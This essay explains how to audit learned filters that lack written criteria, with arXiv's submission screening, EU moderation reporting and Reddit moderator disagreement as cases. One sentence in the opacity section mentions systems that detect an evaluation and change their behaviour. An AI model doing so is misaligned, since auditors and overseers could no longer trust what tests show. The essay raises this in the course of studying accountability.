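# Auditing machine-learning filters that have no written criteria: errors, explanations, accountability and trust

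## What a filter without written criteria is, and why it resists inspection

A machine-learning filter is a program that decides, or helps decide, which items to let through, using a standard learned from examples instead of written rules. Email services use such filters to catch spam, social networks to screen posts, employers to screen job applications, and preprint servers, where scientists post papers before a journal has reviewed them, to screen submissions. A filter's operator is the organisation that runs it and answers for its decisions. A filter has enumerable criteria if a person could work out its decisions from a finite written list of conditions. Many learned filters have no such list. The filter at the preprint server arXiv, for example, was described in 2016 as having "no firm, enumerable criteria". Anyone who audits such a filter, that is, checks whether it works as it should,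 has no written criteria to compare its decisions with.

### From examples to a decision

Most of these filters are classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. To train one, the operator collects items that people have already labelled, say 50,000 emails, each marked as spam or not spam. Software turns every email into features, which are numbers that describe it: whether the word "free" occurs, how many links there are, whether the reply address matches the sender's. Each feature has a weight. In the simplest common design, logistic regression, the classifier multiplies each feature x by its weight w, adds the results to a constant b, and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

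s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Training can start with every weight at zero. The software scores a labelled email, subtracts the score from the label (1 for spam, 0 for anything else), and adds a small fraction of the difference to the weight of each feature present, so those weights rise if the score was too low and fall if it was too high. After many passes the scores match the labels about as well as the formula allows. A deep neural network stacks many such sums in layers, with millions of weights or more, and its inner layers build features that no person specified.

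The operator then picks a threshold, the score above which the filter flags an item. A flagged item may be sent to human review, moved somewhere less visible, or rejected. Some spam filters have two thresholds and label items that score between them "unsure".

A keyword rule might flag any email containing both "free" and "pills". A learned filter for the same job might have thousands of weights, including (the numbers are invented) +0.9 for "free", +2.1 for "pills", +0.4 for "unsubscribe" and −1.3 for "meeting", with a constant of −1.5. An advertisement containing "free", "pills" and "unsubscribe" sums to 1.9, which gives a score of 0.87. A pharmacist's email containing "free", "pills" and "meeting" sums to 0.2, which gives a score of 0.55. With a threshold of 0.8, the learned filter flags only the advertisement, while the keyword rule flags both emails.

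The learned filter does better here, but an auditor learns less from reading it. She can understand the keyword rule at a glance, predict its decision on any email without a computer, and object to it on behalf of pharmacists. The learned filter's weights are just as exact, but the reason for any one flag is a sum to which every feature contributed a little, and nobody at the company decided that "meeting" should count 1.3 in an email's favour. A person did choose the threshold, and can defend it.

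*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems partly by who or what sets their rules and whether experts can inspect them. People write the rules of a hand-coded system. A glass-box system learns its rules from data, but experts can still inspect them. The paper's example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a logistic regression that scores families in a Pennsylvania county from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Auditors can examine its weights. Even experts can't understand a black-box system, such as a deep neural network, by inspecting it, so auditors have to test its behaviour instead. The boundary between these types is gradual, since a person may be unable to follow a linear regression with thousands of variables or thousands of intersecting hand-written rules.

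### Two ways to be wrong

A false positive is an acceptable item that the filter flags. A false negative is an unacceptable item that it lets through. If the weights stay the same, raising the threshold can reduce false positives but risks more false negatives. An operator who promises fewer wrongful rejections and changes only the threshold is therefore also accepting the risk that more unacceptable items get through.

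How bad a filter looks depends heavily on the base rate, the share of incoming items that are unacceptable. Suppose a filter flags 90% of unacceptable items and 3% of acceptable ones. If 10,000 items arrive and 2% are unacceptable, it correctly flags 180 items and wrongly flags 294, so most of the flagged items are acceptable. If 40% are unacceptable, the same filter correctly flags 3,600 and wrongly flags 180, so fewer than one flag in twenty is a mistake. An operator that reports only "97% of good submissions pass" therefore leaves out what a flagged author most needs to know, which is how likely a flag is to be wrong.

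### Why operators give up written rules

One reason a filter may have no written criteria is that nobody can write them. The sociologist Jenna Burrell observes in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), a starting point for much of the later work on opaque algorithms, that spam has no agreed definition. The word's meaning has also changed. ZNetwork's *A short history of spam* traces how users of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, came to use it for commercial messages, such as an advertisement from lawyers offering a real service. Later spam included advertisements for quack weight-loss pills and counterfeit watches, and letters from supposed princes with a million dollars to share. A definition based on the lawyers' advertisement would be a poor guide to this later spam. But most people can sort their own mail at a glance, and a filter can be trained on the sorted messages without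 a written definition.

The people being filtered also adapt. A spammer who learns that "pills" triggers a rule will misspell it, and somebody then has to write another rule. With a learned filter, the operator can retrain on the latest complaints. Similar adaptation happens outside email. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) cites research on Uber drivers who used online communities to coordinate against the company's software, while Uber kept updating it to close the loopholes. As a result, the filter an auditor examined in March may not be the one running in June.

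Rystrøm and colleagues say black-box systems perform better on images, free text and other high-dimensional data. They also trace the breakdowns of benefits systems in several American states to written rules that programmers had coded incorrectly or that distorted the policy. But Cofone and Strandburg point out that operators often lose little accuracy by choosing a more explainable model. Where that is true, an operator who chooses an opaque one cannot claim that the technology required it.

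### Three kinds of opacity

Burrell's paper distinguishes three reasons why an outsider cannot see how such a system reaches its decisions: the operator may be keeping it secret, the outsider may lack the technical skill to understand it, or there may be a mismatch between optimisation in very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning" (Burrell, quoted in *Data over dialogue*, 2025). Each feature is one dimension. Training adjusts all the weights together, so the weight on one word depends on which other words tend to appear with it, and the resulting weights need not match any concept a person would use.

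If a filter is hard to inspect because its owner keeps it secret, the law can require disclosure. In *What's happening inside the black box* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher gives the two usual justifications for secrecy, protecting a trade secret and stopping people from gaming the system. He replies that people can reveal what they have chosen to conceal, if need be only to public auditors like those who examine new medicines. Sometimes disclosure would be enough. For example, COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a fairly simple statistical model. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if the law gave them access.

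Cofone and Strandburg are sceptical of the gaming defence in particular. They argue that disclosure seriously raises the risk of gaming only if four conditions hold together: the filter relies on imperfect stand-ins for what the operator cares about, people can change the disclosed characteristics, the change is worth the effort and expense, and it improves the result without making the person or item more deserving. A spam filter's word weights plausibly meet all four conditions, but a description of its training data does not, because spammers cannot alter the designer's choices. They also warn that an operator may invoke gaming or trade secrecy to hide poor decisions, which is a good reason for someone else to judge the claim.

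When a filter is opaque because people lack the skill to understand it, the remedy is education or help from intermediaries. Lepri, Staiano and colleagues (2016), in *The Tyranny of Data*, suggest better teaching of computational thinking and independent experts to advise the people affected by decisions. Danaher also suggests specialist journalists. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) emphasises that this opacity depends as much on the reader as on the filter, because a system can be understandable in principle even if the person faced with it can't understand it in practice.

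Proposed remedies for the mismatch differ. Lepri and colleagues would replace the model with one that people can interpret, and accept some loss of accuracy. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) proposes building decision systems that can explain their own decisions. This keeps the accurate model, but Rystrøm and colleagues object that the explanations available for black-box systems are local approximations and do not give the exact path to the decision. Replacing the model is the more reliable remedy when a simpler one performs nearly as well. Otherwise, an auditor must rely on approximations and tests.

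This is why publishing the code solves only the problem of secrecy. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) calls source code disclosure a partial solution, because nobody can tell an algorithm's effects just by reading it. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) notes that even experts may fail to predict behaviour from code. A learned filter adds another difficulty, because its code mostly describes how to train and run the model, while whatever works as a criterion is in the weights.

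In January 2026 the social network X released the code that picks posts for its users' feeds. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, X's documentation announced that the company had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" and now ranked posts by a neural network's predictions of how users would engage with them. Anyone could read the code, but it contained hardly any criteria. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* reports that a fuller release in August includes the filter for problematic content. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) reports that it also includes the working weights on the signals and states in its headline that copying a post's link counts for 40 times as much as a like. Outsiders can now see what X rewards and argue about it. But if the signals are still a network's predictions, the weights do not explain why the network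 predicts more engagement for one post than for another.

*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* criticizes Burrell for never defining opacity itself. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) divides opacity differently, into opacity that comes from power, from the method of processing, and from what the data contain and how well that holds up when new methods or more data arrive. Rost adds systems that detect an evaluation and change their behaviour. Even full access to the weights is not enough to inspect such systems. Burrell's division is still the most useful for the filters considered here because it pairs each obstacle with a different remedy, though a single filter can present all three obstacles at once.

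### What an audit can ask

An auditor may want to know what a filter does, why it does it, or whether it should do it. People confuse these questions and can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

An auditor can study a filter's decisions without understanding its mechanism, by measuring how many errors it makes, in which direction, and who bears them. Rost recounts that journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS falsely flagged Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as others, although its method was secret. Cofone and Strandburg would base regulation on such patterns. Operators can publish error rates and outcomes by group without helping anyone game the system, and under their proposal strong disparities would oblige the operator to explain itself or disclose more.

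Finding out why a filter behaves as it does is harder than finding out what it does. Amazon trained a résumé screener on ten years of past applications and found that it penalised those that mentioned women's colleges or sports. Testing revealed this behaviour, but Rystrøm and colleagues explain that the bias came from many weak signals in the hiring history, not from a single rule that an auditor could have found and removed.

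Even when everything else about a filter is known, it can remain unclear whether the filter should act as it does. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a rule that denies benefits to anyone unemployed for more than six months. The rule is perfectly clear, but it may exclude women on maternity leave. Lepri and colleagues describe credit card companies that lowered a customer's limit because other people who shopped at the same places had repaid badly. The pattern may well have been accurate, but no measurement of accuracy can answer the objection that the customer had done nothing wrong.

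### Human gatekeepers

Human gatekeepers often cannot state their criteria either. An experienced editor may reject a manuscript within a minute and struggle to give a reason that would have predicted the decision. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of skill tacit knowledge. *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) argues that bureaucracies, which states introduce partly to make their populations legible, also create new opacity. Lepri and colleagues add that the human record in allocating resources is full of extreme bias. It would be odd to demand written criteria of a filter only because it is a machine.

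Still, a machine's bias can affect more papers than one reviewer's. If one of twenty reviewers unreasonably dislikes some kind of paper, and the office assigns papers at random, about 5% of such papers get an unfair review, and an author who resubmits will probably get a different reviewer. If a filter has the same bias, it affects all such papers, and resubmitting the same paper gives the same result until the operator retrains the filter. Even a small error rate also produces many errors when a filter handles many papers.

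There is also nobody to question, because a classifier outputs only a score. A human reviewer's stated reason may be a rationalisation, but a superior can check the reviewer's later decisions against it. An operator that uses a large language model as its filter can ask the model for reasons and will get fluent ones, but Rystrøm and colleagues caution that these can sound authoritative without reflecting the actual basis of the decision.

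A machine filter is easier to audit than a human editor in one respect. Its operator can freeze a copy and let an auditor submit the same manuscript a thousand times with one word altered each time. No editor will do that many readings, and by the second an editor would remember the first.

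## A documented case: arXiv's submission filter

Few operators have let an outsider describe their filter in detail, but arXiv did so about ten years ago. The physicist Paul Ginsparg, who founded the server in 1991 and wrote its early software, explained the filter to the sociologist Luis Reyes-Galindo. Reyes-Galindo also interviewed five of the volunteer scientists who moderate submissions in their own fields. His article *Automating the Horae* (2016), the source of the phrase "no firm, enumerable criteria", links the lack of criteria to machine-learning software that arXiv was constantly retraining and adjusting.

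arXiv relied on software because it had few people. It handled about 100,000 submissions a year with fewer than six full-time employees and 135 named moderators, nearly all of them unpaid. It also worked fast. The science magazine Nautilus reported in 2016 that a paper arriving before 4 p.m. on a weekday was due online at 8 p.m., which sometimes left a moderator only four hours to object. A paper without a flag went online whether or not a moderator had approved it. For the most part, then, the filter determined which papers a person would look at closely.

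### Three stages of screening

The first stage checked the form of a submission. Ginsparg's examples are authors who always choose the wrong category, swap their first and last names, or upload two copies of the source file so that the text appears twice. A staff member then looked at the submission before it went any further. Most of these checks could go on a written list. arXiv also gave much less scrutiny, or none, to authors at recognised academic institutions, and required others to get endorsements from established users. According to Reyes-Galindo, these fairly simple barriers stopped most submissions from outside institutional physics before the more complicated software was used.

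The second stage sorted papers by subject. It ignored the few hundred most common words, such as "the" and "of", and counted the technical words that remained. The method, naive Bayes, compares how probable those counts would be in each category. Suppose, with invented numbers, that papers on gravity use "horizon" 20 times and "superconducting" 0.5 times per 1,000 technical words. Papers on superconductivity use "horizon" 0.5 times and "superconducting" 40 times. Each "horizon" then multiplies the odds in favour of gravity by 20/0.5 = 40, and each "superconducting" multiplies the odds in favour of superconductivity by 80. If the two categories are equally large, a paper with three uses of "horizon" and none of "superconducting" is 40³ = 64,000 times as likely to belong under gravity as under superconductivity. The method is called "naive" because it treats every word as independent evidence,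 although words like "black" and "hole" tend to occur together.

Nautilus reports that Ginsparg wrote the first version of arXiv's filter in a few hours and let the program work out which words best predicted how moderators had classified earlier papers, rather than giving it a list of words. The moderators liked it. One told Reyes-Galindo that he didn't always agree with its suggestions, but that when he wanted to move a paper, its suggestion usually matched the category he had in mind.

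The third stage did the reverse, discarding the technical words and keeping the most common words, which computer scientists call stop words. Their frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. Individual papers depart from this pattern in ways that depend on the field and the author. Counting every stop word in a paper gives a few hundred numbers, too many to compare by eye, so Ginsparg compressed them with principal component analysis. This technique finds the direction along which papers differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining difference, and so on. Keeping only the first few directions makes it possible to plot each paper as a point on a simple map.

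Two words are enough to show the idea. Suppose physicists typically write "we" 10 times and "the" 70 times per 1,000 words, while computer scientists write them 15 and 55 times (these numbers are also invented). On a graph with one axis for each word, the papers form two clumps, and the first principal component is the line that runs through both. An essay with 9 uses of "we" and 54 of "the" per 1,000 words uses "we" about as often as a physicist and "the" about as often as a computer scientist, so neither count looks odd alone. But if the clumps are tight, the essay lies well away from both, and the filter flags it as an outlier.

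### Fringe papers and the question of quality

Ginsparg built the subject classifier only to spare moderators the work of re-sorting papers. He then noticed that it occasionally failed to place a paper in any category, and that these papers tended to be fringe science. He told Reyes-Galindo that he had "inadvertently" built "The Holy Grail of Crackpot Filtering". In the invented example, a paper that uses "horizon" twice and "superconducting" twice has odds of only 80²/40² = 4 to 1 in favour of superconductivity, and the mixture would be strange in either field. A grand theory that borrows vocabulary from many fields produces this sort of result. The same authors also stood out in the analysis of stop words, which uses no physics vocabulary.

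His explanation is that people who train in a field, and read and write its papers for years, pick up a very specific way of writing that outsiders do not reproduce. But he was surprised that a classifier "tuned to figure out category" seemed to detect quality. Reyes-Galindo answers that arXiv uses interest to an existing research community as a stand-in for quality. The software measures how closely a paper resembles what those communities already write, which is narrower than interest.

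Resemblance and quality go together to some extent. One moderator recalled rejecting a paper that fitted no category, and suggested that if you can't tell where to put a paper, "maybe it's because there is really nothing there to put." But a good paper that joins two distant fields can also fit no category. Since about 2008, for example, physicists have used the mathematics of black holes to model superconductors, and a filter trained only on older papers might well have flagged the first of these. Similarly, the work of counterculture physicists in the 1970s fed into quantum information science, but the historian of physics David Kaiser told Nautilus he doubted that some of their more colourful ideas would have made it onto arXiv. A poor match is therefore a good reason to have a person read a paper but not to reject it, and arXiv did send outliers to moderators instead of rejecting them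 automatically.

The style filter may also flag competent scientists more often because of their native language. Ginsparg says that the use of stop words varies mainly with a paper's subject and its author's native language. The outlier in the invented example, which has 54 uses of "the" where a physicist would normally have 70, could be a crank's essay or a sound physics paper by someone whose first language is Russian, which has no word for "the".

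Collins, Ginsparg and Reyes-Galindo (2017), in *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge*, mention that the filter takes account of deviations due to English being an author's second language, but do not explain how. The training data may be part of the explanation. If thousands of accepted papers are by Russian speakers, the filter treats their style as part of what is normal. This would help least with languages whose speakers have few papers on arXiv. To check whether the filter disadvantages those speakers, an auditor would need to know how often it flags acceptable papers by authors with different first languages, and arXiv has not published those figures.

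### What a flag leads to

A moderator could publish a flagged paper in the category the author chose, move it to another specialist category, mark it as suitable for general physics (or general mathematics) "at best", or reject it. Moderators were meant to reject a paper if a competent journal editor in the field would not send it to referees, and arXiv told them to accept it if they were in doubt. One moderator thought he had rejected three papers in ten years, or perhaps five.

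Between July 2014 and June 2015, arXiv received 55,667 physics submissions, rejected 537 of them (slightly under 1%) and moved another 302 into general physics. Ginsparg compared these decisions with the filter's output, and Collins and colleagues report that the filter had flagged 88% of the rejected papers and 91% of those moved to general physics. These two percentages exclude submissions that the software could not process, such as very short papers and papers not in English.

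These figures show that the filter caught most of the papers that moderators turned down, but not how many acceptable papers it flagged. It could have flagged 1% or 5% of the roughly 54,800 papers that moderators neither rejected nor moved to general physics, and the published figures would be consistent with either rate. At 1%, it would have flagged about 550 of these papers, and more than half of all its flags would have led to a rejection or a demotion. At 5%, it would have flagged about 2,700, and only about one flag in five would have led to either outcome.

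The 88% is also probably too high. Papers without a flag usually went online without further review, so if the filter missed an unacceptable paper and no moderator noticed, the comparison counted that paper as acceptable. Moderators caught some of the filter's misses, which is why the figure isn't 100%, but nobody knows how many they overlooked.

A paper moved to general physics can still be read on arXiv, unlike a rejected one, but the move carries a stigma. Ginsparg created the category for authors who had credentials but whose papers interested no existing community. arXiv's website did not describe it as inferior, but in online comments collected by Reyes-Galindo, physicists called it a "trash bin" and a home for "laymen's fantasies". Ginsparg said that being moved there was "not a devastating black mark", though it looked odd.

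When arXiv puts a paper in general physics, fewer of the people it is meant for see it. Specialists read the daily listings in their own category, and two moderators said that many students read only the arXiv version of a paper. None of the moderators and journal editors in the study could imagine a journal rejecting a paper because arXiv had put it in general physics, but some younger researchers feared this would happen. The decision could also be hard to reverse. arXiv refused to post one researcher's paper in the main category for theoretical high-energy physics until a journal had accepted it, so that author faced a stricter requirement at a preprint server than at a journal. Another physicist, who works with unorthodox mathematics, faced the same demand. He got his paper into a conference volume, but arXiv still listed it under general physics.

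### How moderators' decisions return to the filter

arXiv updated the filter partly from moderators' decisions, and moderators saw the subject classifier's results when they made those decisions. Reyes-Galindo points out that this forms a loop. Imagine that a few researchers start a new line of work with unfamiliar vocabulary. The classifier can't place their first paper and flags it. A moderator with four hours and a queue sees that the paper matches no category and moves it to general physics. When arXiv next updates the software, that decision becomes one of its examples, and the group's second paper resembles a paper that a moderator has already demoted. The filter's agreement with its moderators improves, even if the first decision was wrong.

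The loop can also correct mistakes. If the moderator reads the flagged paper and publishes it where the author wanted, the software gains an example of acceptable work in the new style. The outcome therefore depends on how independently moderators judge. The moderators Reyes-Galindo interviewed resisted the idea that the filter strongly shaped their decisions. He did not test this, but he cites psychological experiments in which people using automated aids became biased towards the aids' output. A simple test would be to hide the classifier's results from moderators for a random sample of papers and see whether they decide differently.

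An author's record can create a second feedback loop. Ginsparg told Nautilus that the screening may flag people whose earlier submissions arXiv has rejected, though he denied that arXiv keeps a blacklist. A wrong rejection can therefore make the screening more likely to flag the author's next paper, whatever it contains.

### Four papers put through the filter

Ginsparg's comparison treats the moderators' decisions as correct. Collins and colleagues also ran a small test against a different standard, whether specialists take a paper seriously. The sociologist Harry Collins had studied gravitational-wave physicists for many years, and Reyes-Galindo had trained as a physicist. Each chose two published papers that he believed were technically competent but that specialists ignored, and Ginsparg ran them through the filter. The researchers treated the filter as a generous stand-in for a diligent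 lay reader. If software trained on several hundred thousand papers couldn't recognise a paper that specialists ignore, a citizen reading journals online probably couldn't either.

The filter did not flag Collins's first choice, a 1996 paper by Joseph Weber and B. Radak on correlations between gamma-ray bursts and pulses in gravitational-wave detectors. Weber had founded the field, but most specialists had stopped believing his detections by about 1975. The 1996 claims would have deserved a Nobel Prize if they had been right, but when Collins asked around in the late 1990s, he found nobody who had read the paper.

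His second choice, from 1989, was by M. Aglietta and many co-authors. It reported that detectors in Rome and Maryland had registered coincident signals around the time of the supernova of 1987. By the accepted theory of such detectors, the signals implied that about 2,400 times the mass of the Sun had turned entirely into gravitational waves. *Physical Review* had rejected the paper. The filter did not flag it as fringe, but would have sent it for a second look because it could have belonged under either instrumentation or high-energy physics.

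Reyes-Galindo chose a 2015 paper by V. M. Mostepanenko on the Casimir effect, a tiny force between uncharged surfaces. The paper returned to an old dispute that most of the field had left behind, about how to model metals in precision experiments. An expert whom the authors consulted called such papers technically correct but said that people in the know would think "oh no, not this again!" The authors do not report a separate output for this paper, although their conclusion implies that the filter passed it. The paper had been on arXiv since November 2014, so it may already have been among the filter's examples.

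The last paper, by R. T. Beyer (1978), is about the pressure that sound waves exert. Reyes-Galindo and his colleagues had cited it in their own article until a referee objected that it belonged to a "silly polemic" of the 1970s. The filter would have accepted it as a normal paper.

Collins and colleagues concluded that even the best automated tools of the time could not replace experts' judgment of which work is credible, because that judgment depends on knowing a field's history and personalities, which can rarely be learned from a paper's text. They allowed that future systems with more information might do better. They stressed that they were not calling the four papers false.

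Weber's paper is a clear miss, and one is enough to show that a paper can pass the filter while its own field disregards it. The four cases cannot show how often this happens, because the authors deliberately picked hard ones and had no comparison group. The filter does catch some discredited work. It would have flagged another paper, which claimed that the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO could never detect what its builders were looking for. Even if the authors had drawn the four papers at random, a filter that catches half of all such papers would miss all four one time in sixteen. The authors also acknowledge that two of the cases are weak, because the verdict on Beyer rests on one referee and some physicists still thought highly of Mostepanenko's work.

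No one submitted the opposite kind of paper either, one with sound content but unusual vocabulary or style, so the test did not measure false positives. It also isn't clear that the filter was wrong to pass Weber's paper. Specialists had no interest in it, which counts against it under arXiv's policy, but moderators are told to accept papers when in doubt, so one might have posted it anyway. arXiv did post a 2008 paper that defended the supernova result, and by 2015 the main high-energy physics database listed one citation of it, in a footnote to a doctoral thesis.

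### Screening since the arrival of chatbots

A filter that looks for professional-sounding prose is useful only while such prose is hard to produce. Singh (2025), in *On arXiv, an Influx of AI Slop Pits Surface Against Substance*, reports Ginsparg's account of how that changed. Ginsparg's son had asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe, and in under five minutes it produced a formatted paper with figures and references, and instructions for submitting it to arXiv. arXiv's rejection rate had climbed since 2023, and Ginsparg attributed the surge mainly to new submitters. Moderators who used to recognise a weak paper at a glance now had to follow its argument to find that steps were missing. Ginsparg suspected that reviewers unconsciously treat good prose as a sign of good work, and said that with language models "that signal could be inverted".

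The 2016 filter presumably has the same problem. Language models have learned from a great deal of scientific writing, so a paper written by one can use the right technical words for its category, and use "we" and "the" about as often as other papers do, without containing a coherent argument.

Ginsparg was therefore building prototypes of new detectors. They measured the density of the text and its stop-word patterns. They also looked for the bullet-point structure of presentation slides, which is common in chatbot output, and for traces of machine translation that might reveal pasted paragraphs. Singh emphasises that they were meant to select papers for closer human review, not to serve as a blunt AI detector, since many uses of AI are harmless. Even so, scientists who once stood out because they wrote in a second language may now stand out for polishing their English with a chatbot or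 a translation program.

By 2026 arXiv was using new screening software, but it has disclosed little about it. CERN Courier (2026), in *arXiv's one-strike rule on AI*, reported in July that a detection algorithm identifies suspect papers and that a "quality-assurance tool" or a moderator can flag a submission and hold it for review. Scientific American had put the share of submissions on hold at roughly 6% in early 2022, with about 2% rejected. According to arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, rejection rates have risen, and the number of held submissions has risen faster. He added that testing and deploying new tools is the hard part, because they soon go out of date as AI improves and authors react.

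Sigurðsson explained in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026) that an established author's next paper still usually passes unless something raises a concern, while new authors get a closer look. In most cases a moderator only glances at the title and abstract.

arXiv has added several public rules while its software has become harder to describe. Since October 31, 2025, it has required review articles and position papers in computer science to come with proof that a journal or conference has accepted them after peer review. The Decoder explained that arXiv lacked the resources for in-depth checks and would rely more on outside reviewers. In July 2026 arXiv clarified that authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to papers that do not exist or a leftover chatbot note telling the author to fill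 in the real numbers. An author can dispute this kind of evidence much more easily than a score based on stop words, because anyone can look up a reference.

The broadest rule came on October 1, 2026, when arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month. Boboris (2026) announced the limit for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calling it a "stopgap" that would give arXiv time to improve its moderation tools. Submissions had grown from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions had led to almost 9,000 support tickets.

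The limit of two submissions a month is a clear criterion, but it is unrelated to a paper's quality. Avasthi (2026), in *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To*, objects that how much science enters the record now depends on volunteer moderators' time, regardless of how much science people are doing. She also notes that rejected submissions count towards the limit. An author whose paper is wrongly rejected therefore also loses half of that month's allowance. The limit also makes the filter harder to study from outside, since a researcher testing how it treats different versions of a manuscript could submit only two a month.

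arXiv has not said publicly whether the subject classifier and the stop-word analysis of 2016 are still running, how the current detection algorithm and quality-assurance tool work, or whether Ginsparg's prototypes became part of either. It has not disclosed the software's features, thresholds or training data, how often it retrains the software, or how much an author's record counts. It has also not released how many papers the software flags or what share of those moderators then post unchanged, so outsiders cannot work out how often a flag is wrong.

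## Deciding what counts as an error when no rule settles it

Even if arXiv published every flag its software raised, an auditor would need a reference label for each paper to tell which flags were wrong. This label is a judgment, usually a person's, that the auditor compares with the filter's decision. Whether the decision counts as an error can depend on which judgment the auditor uses. Passing Weber's 1996 paper on gravitational waves counts as correct if the label is the decision of the journal that published it, but as an error if the label is the opinion of specialists in the field.

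European law leaves this choice largely to the platforms. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires them to report the precision of their automated moderation (the share of removed items that broke the rules) and its recall (the share of rule-breaking items that it caught). Platforms must describe their method, but the instructions do not specify who decides whether an item broke the rules. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the first reports, which cover the second half of 2025. X reported a recall of 98.65% and Facebook 52%. YouTube reported 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements. The filters are unlikely to differ this much, but without a common reference label nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the filters and how much from the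 definitions.

### Where a reference label can come from

The easiest labels to obtain are decisions the operator's staff have already made. There are often thousands, and they reflect the standard the operator actually applies. But staff mostly see what the filter sends them, so an unacceptable item that nobody reviewed counts as acceptable. If staff have a bias, a filter that copies it scores well. At arXiv, moderators' decisions were also fed back into the software, so a high score would partly mean that the filter had learned to imitate them.

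An auditor can instead ask a fresh panel of experts to judge a set of items. She can include items that the filter passed, hide the filter's scores from the panel, and measure how much the experts agree. This is expensive, and the panel may lack context that a regular moderator would have or apply the wrong standard. Journal referees, for example, would probably reject many papers that arXiv wants to post.

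In an appeal, someone who has heard from the person affected reviews the decision again, but appeals cover a very unusual selection of decisions. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers a year of rulings on whether social media platforms had followed their own policies. The centre overturned 1,714 of the 2,907 decisions it could review, or 59%. It decided another 7,378 cases for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content, and counting these raises the rate to 88%. The DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* reports that a second body, User Rights, found 84.4% of platforms' decisions unjustified. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them directly.

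None of these percentages is the error rate of moderation as a whole. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 500 of them wrongly. If half of the authors whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and 2% of the others do, there are 250 justified appeals and 190 unjustified ones. If every appeal is decided correctly, 57% succeed, although only 5% of the removals were wrong. Davy adds in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that some groups appeal much more readily than others. A group that rarely appeals can therefore suffer many wrongful removals that the figures don't include.

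Later events can also serve as labels. A journal may publish a paper that the filter flagged, or someone may find a flagged email in the spam folder and answer it. This evidence doesn't depend on the operator's opinion, but it arrives slowly, and the filter affects it, because people rarely see, and so rarely answer, the emails it flags. It may also follow a different standard. People answer fraudulent emails, and journals had published all four of the papers that Collins and colleagues chose because specialists ignored them. Acceptance by a good journal is fairly strong evidence against a flag, but a paper's remaining unpublished is only weak evidence for one, since the author may have given up.

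A fresh panel is usually the best basis for an error rate, because the auditor controls which items it sees and what it knows about them. Appeals and later events are more useful for finding particular mistakes for the panel to review.

### How often moderators disagree on Reddit

Whichever label an auditor picks, it means little unless people agree on it reasonably well. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied disagreement among the volunteers who moderate Reddit. They collected five years of public logs from 24 subreddits, the site's self-governing discussion groups. The logs contain about 4.3 million approvals and removals by 783 human moderators and 67 bots. They left out everything after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, in case language models had changed how people moderate. They called a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or bot, had taken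 opposite actions on the same item, and treated the last action as correct.

Disputed cases made up 13.54% of all actions, which the paper describes as one case in seven. A disputed case has at least two actions by definition, so the share of comments in dispute could be well below one in seven.

Most disputes started with a bot. In 87% of them a bot acted first and a human last, and in 93% of those the human simply approved what the bot had removed. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because its filter for a banned topic, transgender issues, matched the letters "tren". (The paper also says that only 46% of disputes involved a bot, which is hard to reconcile with the 87% unless the lower figure counts actions instead of cases.)

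Human moderators also overruled each other. In 11,587 pairs of contradictory human decisions, the moderator who reversed the other had served 51 days longer on average. The authors interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. But the same pattern would appear if junior moderators were reluctant to overrule senior ones, so the final decision may reflect seniority as well as good judgment.

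Among the minority of comments with a usable explanation in the log, trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading, in which users of one subreddit descend on another, were also more common among disputes. Rules about format, such as a minimum length, made up about 11% of undisputed cases and caused little argument. Anyone can check a comment's length, but whether it is trolling depends on what the commenter intended.

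The true rate of disagreement could be higher or lower than the rate in these logs. The subreddits had volunteered to publish their logs and were mainly political or controversial, which probably increased disputes. But "undisputed" often means only that nobody looked at the comment again, and more disagreements would have appeared if a second moderator had judged every comment.

Alipour and colleagues also asked six language models to decide a balanced sample of 24,000 cases, given the subreddit's description and rules. They scored the models by macro-F1, which averages performance on approvals and removals and is about 0.5 for random guessing. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and 0.59 on disputes involving a bot, but only about 0.51 on disputes between humans. The right decision was evidently fairly clear in many of the cases the bots got wrong, while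 disputes between humans were much harder to settle from the comment alone. Newer models may do better, but they can't tell from a comment's text which moderator acted last.

### Why disagreement limits accuracy

If two careful reviewers agree on 90% of items, a filter that copied one of them perfectly would score only 90% against the other. A filter that scores 97% against one reviewer's labels has probably learned some of that person's habits, and could score noticeably lower against a colleague's labels.

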